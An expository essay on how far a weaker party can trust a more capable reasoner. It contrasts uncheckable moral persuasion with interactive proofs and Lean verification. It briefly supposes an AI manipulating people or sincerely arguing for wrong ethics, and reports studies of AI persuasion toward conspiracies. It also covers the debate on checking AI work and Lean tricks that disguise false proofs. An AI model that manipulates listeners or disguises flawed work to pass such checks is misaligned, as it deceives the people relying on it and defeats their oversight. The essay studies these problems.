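# Checkable proofs and uncheckable moral arguments: when to believe a more capable reasoner

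## What does being persuaded by a more capable arguer tell you?

People often have to judge arguments from someone who knows more or reasons better than they do, as patients do with surgeons and jurors do with expert witnesses. AI systems have made this situation more common and more unequal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that in experiments covering 18,978 conversations, AI systems were reliably more persuasive than human experts, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters.

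Each step of a mathematical proof can be made small enough for a weaker reader or a simple program to check, and anyone who has checked every step can accept the theorem regardless of what they think of its author. Ethics has no such procedure. Suppose a more capable AI system gives the trustee of a charity an argument for spending the charity's money on future generations instead of on people alive now. The trustee looks hard for a mistake and finds none. The trustee has learned that the argument is convincing, but it is much less clear how far that supports the conclusion. That depends mostly on how much reason the trustee had to trust the AI system before the conversation began.

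### Provers, verifiers and the strength of evidence

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem takes, calls the strong party in an exchange the prover and the weak one the verifier. The prover tries to convince the verifier of a claim, and the verifier decides whether to accept it. Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, compares this with a courtroom, where the court treats a witness who withstands hostile cross-examination as having proved the facts. The theory allows the prover unlimited computing power and the verifier only a modest amount. The verifier assumes nothing about the prover's good faith because, as Goldreich writes, "if the verifier trusts the prover then no proof is needed."

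*Interactive proofs*, an early draft of a chapter in the textbook *Computational Complexity* by Arora and Barak (2007), gives a simple example. Marla says that she can tell Coke from Pepsi by taste, and Arthur doubts it. While Marla's back is turned, Arthur pours the drinks into two unmarked cups, choosing at random which goes on the left. She tastes both and names them, and they repeat this for 50 rounds. Arthur can check her answers without being able to taste the difference himself, because he knows which cup holds the Coke. If Marla can taste the difference, she gets every round right and Arthur accepts her claim. This property, that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted, is called completeness. If she can't, she has to guess, and her chance of guessing right 50 times running is 1 in 2<sup>50</sup>, or about one in a quadrillion. This is the soundness error, the highest probability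 with which any prover, however clever, can get the verifier to accept a false claim.

We can compare a check like Arthur's with ordinary persuasion by using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. *Likelihood ratio*, an entry on the website LessWrong, gives the example of a murder by poison. A detective thinks that Professor Plum would have used poison with probability 25% if he were the killer, and that Mrs. White would have with probability 5% if she were. The likelihood ratio for Plum over White is therefore 25/5, or 5. The detective multiplies the earlier odds by this number, so even odds become 5 to 1 that Plum is the killer, or about 83% if these are the only suspects. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim.

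### The ratio for persuasion

Take a claim C, and suppose the adviser argues for whichever side it favours. Let *q* be the probability that this is the true side. Let *s* be the probability that the adviser, having taken a side, persuades the listener, and suppose for now that *s* is the same for true and false conclusions. The listener hears a case for C and finds it convincing. If C is true, the probability of this is *q* × *s*. If C is false, the adviser must have picked the wrong side and then succeeded with it, which has probability (1 − *q*) × *s*. The likelihood ratio is therefore

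*qs* / ((1 − *q*)*s*) = *q* / (1 − *q*).

The persuasive success cancels out of the ratio. With *q* at 0.5 the ratio is 1, so the listener has no reason to change their view, however overwhelming the case felt. With *q* at 0.9 the ratio is 9, and a trustee who had given C one chance in five should now give it about 69%. A one-line verdict from the adviser, without an argument, would have justified the same 69%, because the adviser sides with C with probability *q* if C is true and 1 − *q* if it is false. Finding the case unconvincing makes no difference either, because 1 − *s* then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

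Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a blog essay by Scott Alexander, gives a well-known informal version of this reasoning. As a young man, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and found the books obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, which did too. He stopped trusting these reactions after reading other cranks. Each seemed to have practically proved a theory, but the theories contradicted one another, so most of them had to be false. Alexander had in effect measured his own *s* for false conclusions in ancient history and found it close to 1. He concluded that in such a field a convincing argument is no evidence for its conclusion, and that he should keep his prior opinion. He also chose to believe the professors of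 archaeology, which matches the other half of the model, since a source's reliability can still help distinguish true conclusions from false ones when the arguments cannot.

Philosophers would say that the listener's reasons here have been undercut. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between a belief and its grounds without supporting the opposite belief, as when someone learns that a red light is shining on a wall that looks red. According to *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, AI that is extremely persuasive without being equally truthful would produce this kind of defeat on a large scale, for beliefs that people form through argument generally. In the model, undercutting is the case where *q* is 0.5. When *q* is lower, the argument counts against its own conclusion. An adviser with *q* at 0.1 argues for falsehoods nine times in ten,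 so a listener who knows this and hears it make an excellent case for C should become less confident of C.

### What a check changes

Now let the adviser submit a proof, and let the listener run a check that accepts every correct proof and has soundness error *d*. Assume that an adviser on the true side has a correct proof to give. If C is true, the adviser argues for it and passes with probability *q*. If C is false, it argues for C and passes with probability at most (1 − *q*) × *d*. The ratio is at least

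*q* / ((1 − *q*)*d*).

This is the old ratio multiplied by 1/*d*. Prior trust still matters, but a small *d* can outweigh it. If *q* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.01, the ratio is about 11, so a listener can reasonably believe a claim that has passed the check even if the adviser is wrong nine times in ten. The table assumes even prior odds and treats *d* as the actual rate at which false claims pass the check.

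| *q* | Ratio from persuasion alone | Confidence afterwards | Ratio after a check with *d* = 0.01 | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1% | 1.01 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 10% | 11 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 100 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 90% | 900 | 99.9% |

The top row marks a limit. If an adviser is right one time in a hundred and the check lets through one false claim in a hundred, a claim that passes is about as likely to be false as true. A verifier who expects worse advisers than that needs a smaller *d*. Proof protocols can provide one, since repeating a suitable test *k* times can cut an error of one half to 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. At Arthur's error rate of one in a quadrillion, how reliable anyone thinks Marla is hardly matters once her claim passes.

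### Honesty is only part of trust

The number *q* depends on both whether the adviser argues for what it believes and whether those beliefs are right. An honest adviser can therefore have a low *q*, because its beliefs may be wrong, though discussions of dangerous persuasion usually focus on dishonest advisers, such as an AI system that manipulates people for its own ends.

Michael Dickens (2026), in *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?*, gives a reason to expect this particularly in ethics. Nobody knows how to train an AI system to be good at philosophy, or how to tell whether the training has worked, so Dickens expects advanced AI to be worse at philosophy than at skills that people can measure. Trying to train it anyway may make it better at persuading people of incorrect positions. Suppose a developer asks a model for philosophical arguments, has professional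 philosophers grade them, and trains the model towards high grades. This training rewards whatever the philosophers find convincing, so if they share a blind spot, the model learns to make persuasive arguments whose errors they miss.

Even if the developer succeeded completely in making the system friendly and sincere, the system could still come to believe a mistaken ethics and argue for it more skillfully than any human opponent could. Its listeners might then commit themselves to a bad course that is hard to reverse.

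Honesty can add little to the evidence an adviser's argument provides. Suppose the adviser holds the right view on a moral question with probability 0.6, and argues for the view it holds 95% of the time and for the opposite view otherwise. Then *q* is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.59, and the ratio is about 1.4. If the adviser were perfectly honest, the ratio would rise only to 1.5. The ratio is low almost entirely because the adviser's view is right only 60% of the time, which a lie detector would not reveal. A check like Arthur's covers both dishonesty and error, because Marla will misname the cups whether she is lying about her palate or sincerely wrong about it.

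Without a check, the listener needs some other way to estimate *q*. Courts face the same difficulty with forensic experts. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific* (2024) distinguishes courts that defer to an expert from courts that reason about the expert's opinion as evidence. For a court that reasons, the weight of the opinion depends on validation data, such as results on cases where the truth was known. Moral advice has no such cases, or at least none that everyone accepts as settled. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* describes finding out which AI process does best on questions with verifiable answers, then giving that process the philosophical questions. This assumes that skill carries over from one kind of question to the other. Some probably does, but one commenter on Dickens's post reports that language models have been surprisingly bad at formal philosophy,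 given how good they are at mathematics. The method also only ranks the processes, and the best of ten may still be wrong about ethics more often than right.

### Relaxing the assumptions

This result depends most on the assumption that the arguer is equally successful at persuading you of true and false conclusions. Without that assumption, the ratio becomes *q*/(1 − *q*) multiplied by *s*<sub>T</sub>/*s*<sub>F</sub>, where *s*<sub>T</sub> is success with true conclusions and *s*<sub>F</sub> is success with false ones. Persuasion is then evidence in its own right, to the extent that true conclusions are easier to argue for than false ones. A formal check is the extreme case, with *s*<sub>T</sub> equal to 1 and *s*<sub>F</sub> no greater than *d*.

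*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports studies in which people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system that argued for or against it. In the first study, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Arguing against the theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for it moved 7% that far. Since nearly all the theories were false, a shift that large has a likelihood ratio of roughly 2.3 in favour of the side being argued, which is some evidence but far less than a ratio of 100 would provide. When the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, the false side's average effect fell to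 4.6 points, compared with 11.0 for the true side. The false side still had some effect, so checking an argument step by step may not be enough outside mathematics, because a selection of true statements can still mislead. Conspiracy theories also concern matters of fact, where true claims have a documentary record behind them that moral claims lack.

An adviser's skill also limits *s*<sub>T</sub>/*s*<sub>F</sub>. No success rate exceeds 1, so if an adviser can talk a listener into false conclusions 90% of the time, the ratio cannot be more than about 1.1. If the adviser is persuasive enough, we therefore don't have to assume that the two rates are nearly equal, because they must be. The exception is the unusual case where the adviser is better at arguing for falsehoods, which lowers the ratio further.

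In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, the philosopher McKenna sees nothing irrational in changing your mind on hearing an AI's arguments, unless AI systems are much less trustworthy than humans, because arguments supply reasons and responding to reasons is ordinary rational behaviour. Most of this fits the model, where the proviso about trustworthiness is a condition on *q*. McKenna also points out that listeners can assess some arguments without knowing anything about the source, because those arguments depend on logical or conceptual points. For such arguments, *s*<sub>F</sub> is low. The remaining disagreement is about how many moral arguments from a much stronger reasoner belong in that group. Following every step is not enough to assess an argument if the adviser chose which steps to show and which objections to leave out.

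The model also assumes that the adviser picks its own side. McKenna compares AI systems to the sophists of ancient Greece, who would argue for any conclusion a client wanted. If a client has told the adviser to argue for C, it will do so whether C is true or false, so its choice of side is no evidence about C. Under equal persuasion the ratio is then 1, however wise the adviser is. A passed check would still give a ratio of at least 1/*d*, provided the adviser supplies a correct proof whenever C is true.

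That last condition is easy to overlook. If an adviser on the true side can produce a proof only a fraction *c* of the time, the guaranteed ratio is multiplied by *c*. With *q* at 0.1, *d* at 0.01 and a proof available one time in twenty, the ratio falls from 11 to about 0.6, and a pass no longer guarantees any support for the claim. If the adviser can search for an argument that happens to pass, *d* must also cover every attempt it makes.

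## How can a weak checker catch a stronger prover's false claim?

Some checks never accept a false claim, so their soundness error is zero. Suppose a prover claims that 8,633 is not a prime number. Working this out from scratch means trying one possible divisor after another. But if the prover adds that 8,633 is 89 × 97, the checker can confirm the claim with one multiplication, and no prover can find two such factors for a prime. Similarly, the AI researcher Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that solving a Sudoku can mean trying many candidates, but checking a finished grid is trivial. The checker compares the grid with the printed clues and looks for repeated digits in any row, column or block.

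Computer scientists call the pair of factors or the finished grid a certificate. The class NP consists of the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a verifier can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) gives the example of a prover, Pat, and a verifier, Vanna. Pat claims that the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that every line connects points of different colours. He shows Vanna a colouring and she checks each line, so if no such colouring exists, any colouring he shows her will fail the check.

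Finding certificates seems to be much harder than checking them, but nobody has proved that it is. The P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, remains open (Fortnow, *Another Step Towards Optiland*, 2026). If the answer were yes, a computer could in theory efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long.

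Some of these problems have turned out to be easier to solve than researchers assumed, including 3-SAT, which asks whether any setting of the variables makes a certain kind of logical formula true. In October 2026 OpenAI published a 3-SAT algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long 3-SAT must take. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the algorithm gives nothing new for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman problem, and it is far too slow to make all of NP easier. Faster solving does not make checking less safe. If factoring became easy, multiplying the factors would still expose a false factorisation, and the verifier would have less need of a prover.

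Certificates are much less helpful for claims that something does not exist. If three colours are not enough, Pat has no colouring to show. A network of 50 points has about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> possible colourings, so he can't go through them all with Vanna. When Lund and colleagues wrote, nobody knew how to convince a sceptical verifier who had to follow fixed rules and never be wrong. They solved this by letting Vanna toss coins, ask questions and accept a tiny chance of error.

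### A random test for matrix multiplication

Randomness can save a verifier a lot of work even without a conversation. A matrix is a table of numbers, and each entry in the product of two matrices A and B combines a row of A with a column of B. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the method taught in school takes a billion multiplications. In 1977 Freivalds found a much faster way to check a product that someone else has computed. Thaler's *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2023) presents a version that does all arithmetic modulo a prime number *p*, which means replacing each result with its remainder after division by *p*.

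Suppose the prover supplies a matrix C and claims that it equals A × B. The verifier picks a random number *r* below *p* and forms the column vector *x* = (1, *r*, *r*<sup>2</sup>, and so on). It then computes C*x* and A(B*x*), multiplying B by *x* first. If C is the true product, the two results agree for every *r*.

If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the prover changes the 50 to 51, and the verifier happens to pick *r* = 10, so that *x* is (1, 10). Multiplying the false C by *x* gives 239 and 553, which leave remainders of 45 and 68 when divided by *p* = 97. Multiplying *x* by B and then by A leaves remainders of 45 and 58. The second remainders differ, so the verifier rejects C.

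Changing 50 to 51 shifts the second answer by *r*, so the verifier would have missed the error only by picking *r* = 0, one possibility in 97. For larger matrices with *n* rows, a mistake in some row of C makes the answers differ by a polynomial in *r* (a sum of multiples of powers of *r*) whose highest power, or degree, is at most *n* − 1. Unless it is zero everywhere, such a polynomial equals zero for at most *n* − 1 values of *r*, so the soundness error is at most (*n* − 1)/*p*.

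With 1,000 rows and a prime near a trillion, the chance of error is below one in a billion, and the check takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion. The work grows as *n*<sup>2</sup>, which is about what it takes just to read the matrices. The fastest known way of multiplying them takes about *n*<sup>2.25</sup> steps and comes from a collection of results that OpenAI released in October 2026, which Fortnow describes in *Open No More* (2026). For large matrices, checking still takes less work than computing, but the gap is smaller than it used to be.

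### Proving that two graphs are different

Freivalds's verifier never asks the prover anything. Graph non-isomorphism, a problem about networks, shows what questions can add. A graph is a set of points, some of which have lines between them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, the prover can simply supply the relabelling. Proving that they are not is harder, because nobody knows a short certificate that works for every such pair. Marla's taste test carries over almost unchanged:

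1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It shuffles the labels on the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph the verifier started from.
4. The verifier rejects the claim if the answer is wrong. Otherwise it starts again with a new coin toss and a new shuffle.

Suppose one graph has four points in a row, connected by three lines, and the other has a hub with lines to three outer points. Shuffling the labels doesn't change how many lines meet at each point, so the prover can recognize the hub and answer correctly every time. In a graph with thousands of points, the difference may be much harder to find. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm that tells whether two graphs are isomorphic (Xiao, Besançon and colleagues, *Graph Isomorphism*, 2025). An honest prover can still answer because its computing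 power is unlimited.

If the prover is lying and the graphs are isomorphic, every relabelling of the first graph is also a relabelling of the second. The random shuffle makes each relabelling equally likely whichever graph the verifier chose, so the shuffled graph contains no information about the coin toss. The prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576. By the formula for a passed check, passing would give a likelihood ratio of more than 10,000 even for an adviser that argues for the true side only one time in a hundred.

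Like Arthur, the verifier doesn't need to tell the two graphs apart itself. It learns that they differ, but not necessarily how.

Someone who only reads a record of the 20 rounds has little reason to be convinced, because the prover and verifier could have agreed on the coin tosses beforehand. The verifier in this protocol must also keep the tosses secret, since a prover who sees them can always answer correctly. Goldwasser and Sipser later proved that any interactive proof has a counterpart in which the verifier shows the prover each toss as it happens, though the prover still can't know future tosses.

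### Checking an enormous sum

The sum-check protocol, which grew out of the work of Lund and colleagues, handles a much wider range of claims. The prover states the total of a polynomial over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With 100 variables there are about 10<sup>30</sup> settings, too many to add up, but the protocol lets a verifier check the total while evaluating the polynomial only once.

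Take *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*xy* + 3*y*, and work modulo 97. Its values at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 0, 1, 3 and 6, which add up to 10. An honest prover who claims this total goes through the following exchange.

1. The prover leaves the first variable open and adds up over the second. This gives *g*(*X*, 0) + *g*(*X*, 1) = 4*X* + 3, which it sends to the verifier.
2. The verifier sets *X* to 0 and to 1, gets 3 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 10. It then picks a random challenge, say 5. At *X* = 5 the message has the value 23, so the prover now has to show that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 23.
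3. The prover fixes the first variable at 5, leaves the second open and sends *g*(5, *Y*) = 5 + 13*Y*.
4. The verifier sets *Y* to 0 and to 1, gets 5 and 18, and confirms that they add up to 23. It picks another random challenge, say 7, at which the message has the value 96.
5. The verifier works out *g*(5, 7) for itself. The result is 5 + 70 + 21 = 96, which matches, so it accepts.

A prover that claims a total of 11 can't send 4*X* + 3 at the first step, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. It has to send a different line, such as 5*X* + 3, whose values of 3 and 8 add up to 11. The verifier rejects anything more complicated than a line, because *g* contains no powers of *x* or *y* above the first. Two different lines meet at one point at most, and these two meet at *X* = 0. At the challenge 5, the false line gives 28 and the true one gives 23.

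The prover must now defend 28, which is also false, so it has to lie again. It might send 5 + 18*Y*, whose values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 23, which add up to 28 as required. At the challenge 7 this gives 131, or 34 modulo 97. The verifier computes *g*(5, 7) = 96, which doesn't match 34, and rejects the claim.

The checker accepts a false total only if a challenge happens to fall on the point where the prover's false line meets the true one. In each round this has probability at most 1/97, so over two rounds the checker accepts a false total with probability at most 2/97, or about 2%. In general, with *v* variables that each appear to at most the power *m*, the soundness error is at most *vm*/*p*. Thaler reports that practical systems often use number systems with at least 2<sup>128</sup> elements. With 100 variables and powers up to 3, the error is then below one in 10<sup>36</sup>.

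The prime also has to be larger than any possible total. 107 is the same as 10 modulo 97, so the verifier in the example would accept a claimed total of 107.

Many claims can be rewritten as claims about sums. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x* and "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*. A logical formula then becomes a polynomial, and its total over all the 0/1 settings of its variables is the number of settings that make the formula true. Pat can therefore write a formula that is true exactly when a colouring is valid, and prove to Vanna that no valid colouring exists by proving that the total is 0. He could not do this with a certificate.

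### What researchers have proved

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the mid-1980s, and Babai developed a closely related model at about the same time. According to lecture notes from MIT, a proof since Euclid had been a list of formulas derived from axioms by fixed rules. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff wanted proofs that reveal nothing except that the claim is true, and they realised that such a list could not do this. In the definition Lund and colleagues use, the verifier must accept a true claim with probability above 2/3 and a false one with probability below 1/3. Repeating the protocol and taking the majority result makes the probability of either error as small as desired.

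Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan showed that interactive proofs can do much more than ordinary certificates, contrary to what researchers generally believed at first. They gave a protocol for the permanent, which counts, for example, the ways to pair off *N* boys with *N* girls when only some pairs are acceptable. The chance that the checker accepts a false count is less than *N*<sup>3</sup>/*p*, where *p* is larger than 1 × 2 × 3 × … × *N*. With 20 boys and 20 girls, that is below one in 100 trillion. Because many other problems reduce to counting, the protocol also gave interactive proofs for a wide range of claims that something does not exist.

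Shamir then extended the technique to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding which player wins a board game of limited length if both play perfectly. A winning strategy may need replies to too many possible moves to write out, but a prover can still convince a weak verifier that one exists. Other researchers had already shown that no problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof. Together, these results give the theorem IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs.

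The PCP theorem, named after probabilistically checkable proofs, is about written proofs. Arora, Safra, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy showed that any NP certificate can be rewritten in a redundant format that a verifier can test by reading only a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the certificate is. If the claim is false, any text the prover submits will fail the test with substantial probability. In Thaler's illustration, a mathematician becomes highly confident of a theorem after looking at a few symbols of its proof.

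That confidence depends on the PCP theorem being true, and the original proof is very hard to read. Fortnow says in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that he gave up on fully understanding it, and that readers sometimes have to trust the authors and whoever else has read the paper. Dinur later found a simpler proof. The argument for the two-variable sum-check is short enough for a verifier to check personally, but users of more elaborate protocols usually rely on experts for the soundness error.

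In these classical results the prover may need an unrealistic amount of computing power. In a sum-check with 100 variables, a prover who follows the instructions directly evaluates the polynomial about 10<sup>30</sup> times, which no existing computer could do. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum addressed this with doubly efficient proofs, in which the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs much faster (Chen, Kalai and Xi, *How to Avoid Debate*, 2026).

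The protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum treats a computation as a stack of layers, each of which adds and multiplies numbers from the layer below. The prover first states the output. The two parties then use sum-check to replace the claim about the top layer with a claim about the next one down, and repeat this until they reach the input, which the verifier can check without help. Each layer requires another exchange, so the method suits computations with few layers. It could let someone with a phone check work done on a supercomputer, as long as both sides agree on exactly what the supercomputer was supposed to compute.

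### Why the prover's extra ability doesn't help

These protocols work against a stronger prover partly because it can't predict the questions. Suppose the dishonest prover in the sum-check example had known that the first challenge would be 5. It could have claimed a total of 11 and sent 47*X* + 79. The values at 0 and 1 are 79 and 126, which add up to 205, or 11 modulo 97. The value at 5 is 314, or 23 modulo 97, which matches the true value. The prover could then have answered honestly for the rest of the exchange, and the verifier would have accepted a false total. Greater intelligence doesn't help the prover here, because it doesn't make a random number easier to guess.

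For the same reason, the prover has to commit to a message before it sees the challenge, and it can't change the message afterwards. If it could restart the exchange whenever a challenge went badly, it would need only about 50 attempts on average to get a false total past a test with an error probability of 2/97.

Random questions would achieve little without a precisely defined claim. At the end of sum-check, the verifier computes *g*(5, 7) itself, and the prover can't dispute the answer because both have the same formula. The formula can also be evaluated at inputs far beyond the 0s and 1s in the original sum, which makes a lie easy to find. If the verifier spot-checked a list of 10<sup>30</sup> terms, it would almost certainly miss a single false one. But in sum-check, a false total forces the prover to send a false line, which differs from the true line at 96 or more of the 97 possible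 challenges.

Chen and colleagues point out that the classical results assume a computation with an exact mathematical description. The results do not carry over in general to computations that consult a source whose answers no formula describes, such as human judgement.

### When checking is harder than producing

Checking an answer can take as much work as producing it, or more. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is healthy would take years, though anyone can propose it in a few seconds.

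John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example from computer science where checking is harder than producing. Writing a program that eventually halts is trivial, but Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always determine whether an arbitrary program halts. Wentworth thinks that people who expect checking to be easier than producing have generalised from NP, which by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

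Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that people who delegate work don't need to judge every possible submission. If someone asks for a program that halts and can't tell whether the one they receive does, they can send it back and ask for another. Other commenters said that the producer should hand over information that makes the work easier to check. For instance, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recognising the result as a product of two primes is hard unless the checker is given the primes. Similarly, the producer of a halting program can supply the number of steps it takes, and the checker can run it for that long if the number isn't too large.

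In the terms of interactive proofs, Christiano's rule of rejecting anything unclear protects soundness but weakens completeness. This tradeoff is worthwhile when honest producers can easily supply something checkable, as they can with halting programs. When they often can't, the checker will reject many true claims along with the false ones.

Wentworth answered that an adversary would look for submissions that seem clear to the checker but are wrong. He also argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. If missing one carried a death sentence, he said, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano responded that nobody would dare to write papers under such a rule either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

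How often a check must catch false claims depends on what the check is for. A reviewer who catches half of them may deter fraud among people who submit work regularly and have a reputation to lose. But when a particular claim passes a check with a soundness error of one half, the odds that the claim is true only double. That adds little to the trust the listener already had if the claim informs a single decision that is hard to reverse.

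The two also disagreed about software security. Christiano accepted that proving a program secure is hard, but argued that it is usually easy to confirm a flaw once someone has pointed it out. He had looked at entries in a contest for writing programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly when shown them. An AI system could therefore help people by searching for flaws in another system's work. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice the flaws that are hard to recognise, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano responded that software offers an independent test, because someone who claims to have found a flaw can demonstrate it by carrying out the attack.

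A prover can show that a program is flawed by pointing to a flaw, which serves as a certificate, but has nothing comparable to point to when a program has no flaws. Even without such a certificate, Pat can use sum-check to convince Vanna that no valid colouring exists. To prove in the same way that a program has no flaws, a prover would need an exact definition of a flaw and enough computing power to account for every possible input.

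## What does a computer-checked proof still leave to trust?

Interactive proofs save the verifier work by replacing most of a proof with a few random questions. With a proof assistant, someone instead writes out the whole proof in a formal language, and a computer checks every step. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took roughly 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI system had generated in 11 days. Like most other recent formal proofs, it uses Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013.

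### How Lean checks a proof

Everything in Lean has a type. The number 2 has the type "natural number". A statement such as 2 + 2 = 4 is itself a type, and its members are the proofs of that statement. An author proves a statement by constructing an object of that type, called a proof object. Lean checks the proof by working out whether the object has that type.

Authors rarely write proof objects by hand. They write short commands, and other parts of Lean turn these into the finished object. Those parts can be complicated or faulty, and the commands can come from an AI system that nobody trusts, because a comparatively small program called the kernel checks the result. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, gives a two-line example:

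```
theorem demo_honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
#print axioms demo_honest
```

The first line gives the theorem's name, statement and proof, in that order. The proof, *rfl*, is short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. Lean defines 2 as the number after the number after 0, and it defines addition by a rule for moving up one number at a time. The kernel applies these definitions and reduces both sides to 4. If the statement were 2 + 2 = 5, the two sides would differ and the kernel would reject the proof.

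The second line makes Lean list the axioms the proof depends on. This proof needs none. Most serious mathematics in Lean uses up to three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice. Authors can also cite Mathlib, a shared library that, according to Hales, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones. The Riemann hypothesis implies the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

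On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. In the note, he explains that a written version had passed 250,000 pages and that posting something so unreadable would be inappropriate. He adds that Claude far outpaced him near the end and that he has little mastery of one of the fields the argument draws on, so even he could not vouch for all of the proof from his own understanding.

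*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the proof. The hard part is an upper bound on certain weighted sums over primes, which the proof obtains from long chains of constructions called theta lifts. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would make those sums exceed the bound, so there is no such zero. The zeta function's symmetry pairs each nontrivial zero on the left with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

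Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a second proposed proof on the same day, a year earlier than planned. Alessandro Masullo had written this 940-page draft without AI, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months going through it. Some eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported problems in the draft, which several readers had found with the help of AI models. Alpöge's proof was far longer and nobody had read it, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

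### Four questions about a Lean proof

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions on his blog Xena in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Eight days later, the communities worked through them.

Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement matches the informal one, since a flawless proof can prove something other than what people wanted. He gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which, for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> is not equal to *c*<sup>*n*</sup>. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed.

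For the Riemann hypothesis this was easy to settle, because the statement was part of Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is much harder to state. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups in the classification. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that an AI system proved it. This is reasonable evidence, since a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably make the classification false, but a proof would not expose a mistake that made the theorem weaker.

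The second question is whether the code compiles. Successful compilation rules out broken steps and missing files. Compiling can require a powerful computer. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he needed one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library, and all obtained the same exported proof file.

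Readers must also trust that the code proves the statement it appears to prove. An author could redefine a familiar term or hide an extra axiom somewhere in 17 million lines. Sonny made seven tiny Lean files that all build successfully. Five of them appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and in another, 1 counts as a prime number. Three of these six tricks alter definitions or types, and every kernel accepts them because the proofs are valid for the altered meanings. Two rely on an added axiom or an unfinished proof, which the list of axioms reveals. The last one bypasses the kernel, so only rechecking the proof with a kernel exposes it.

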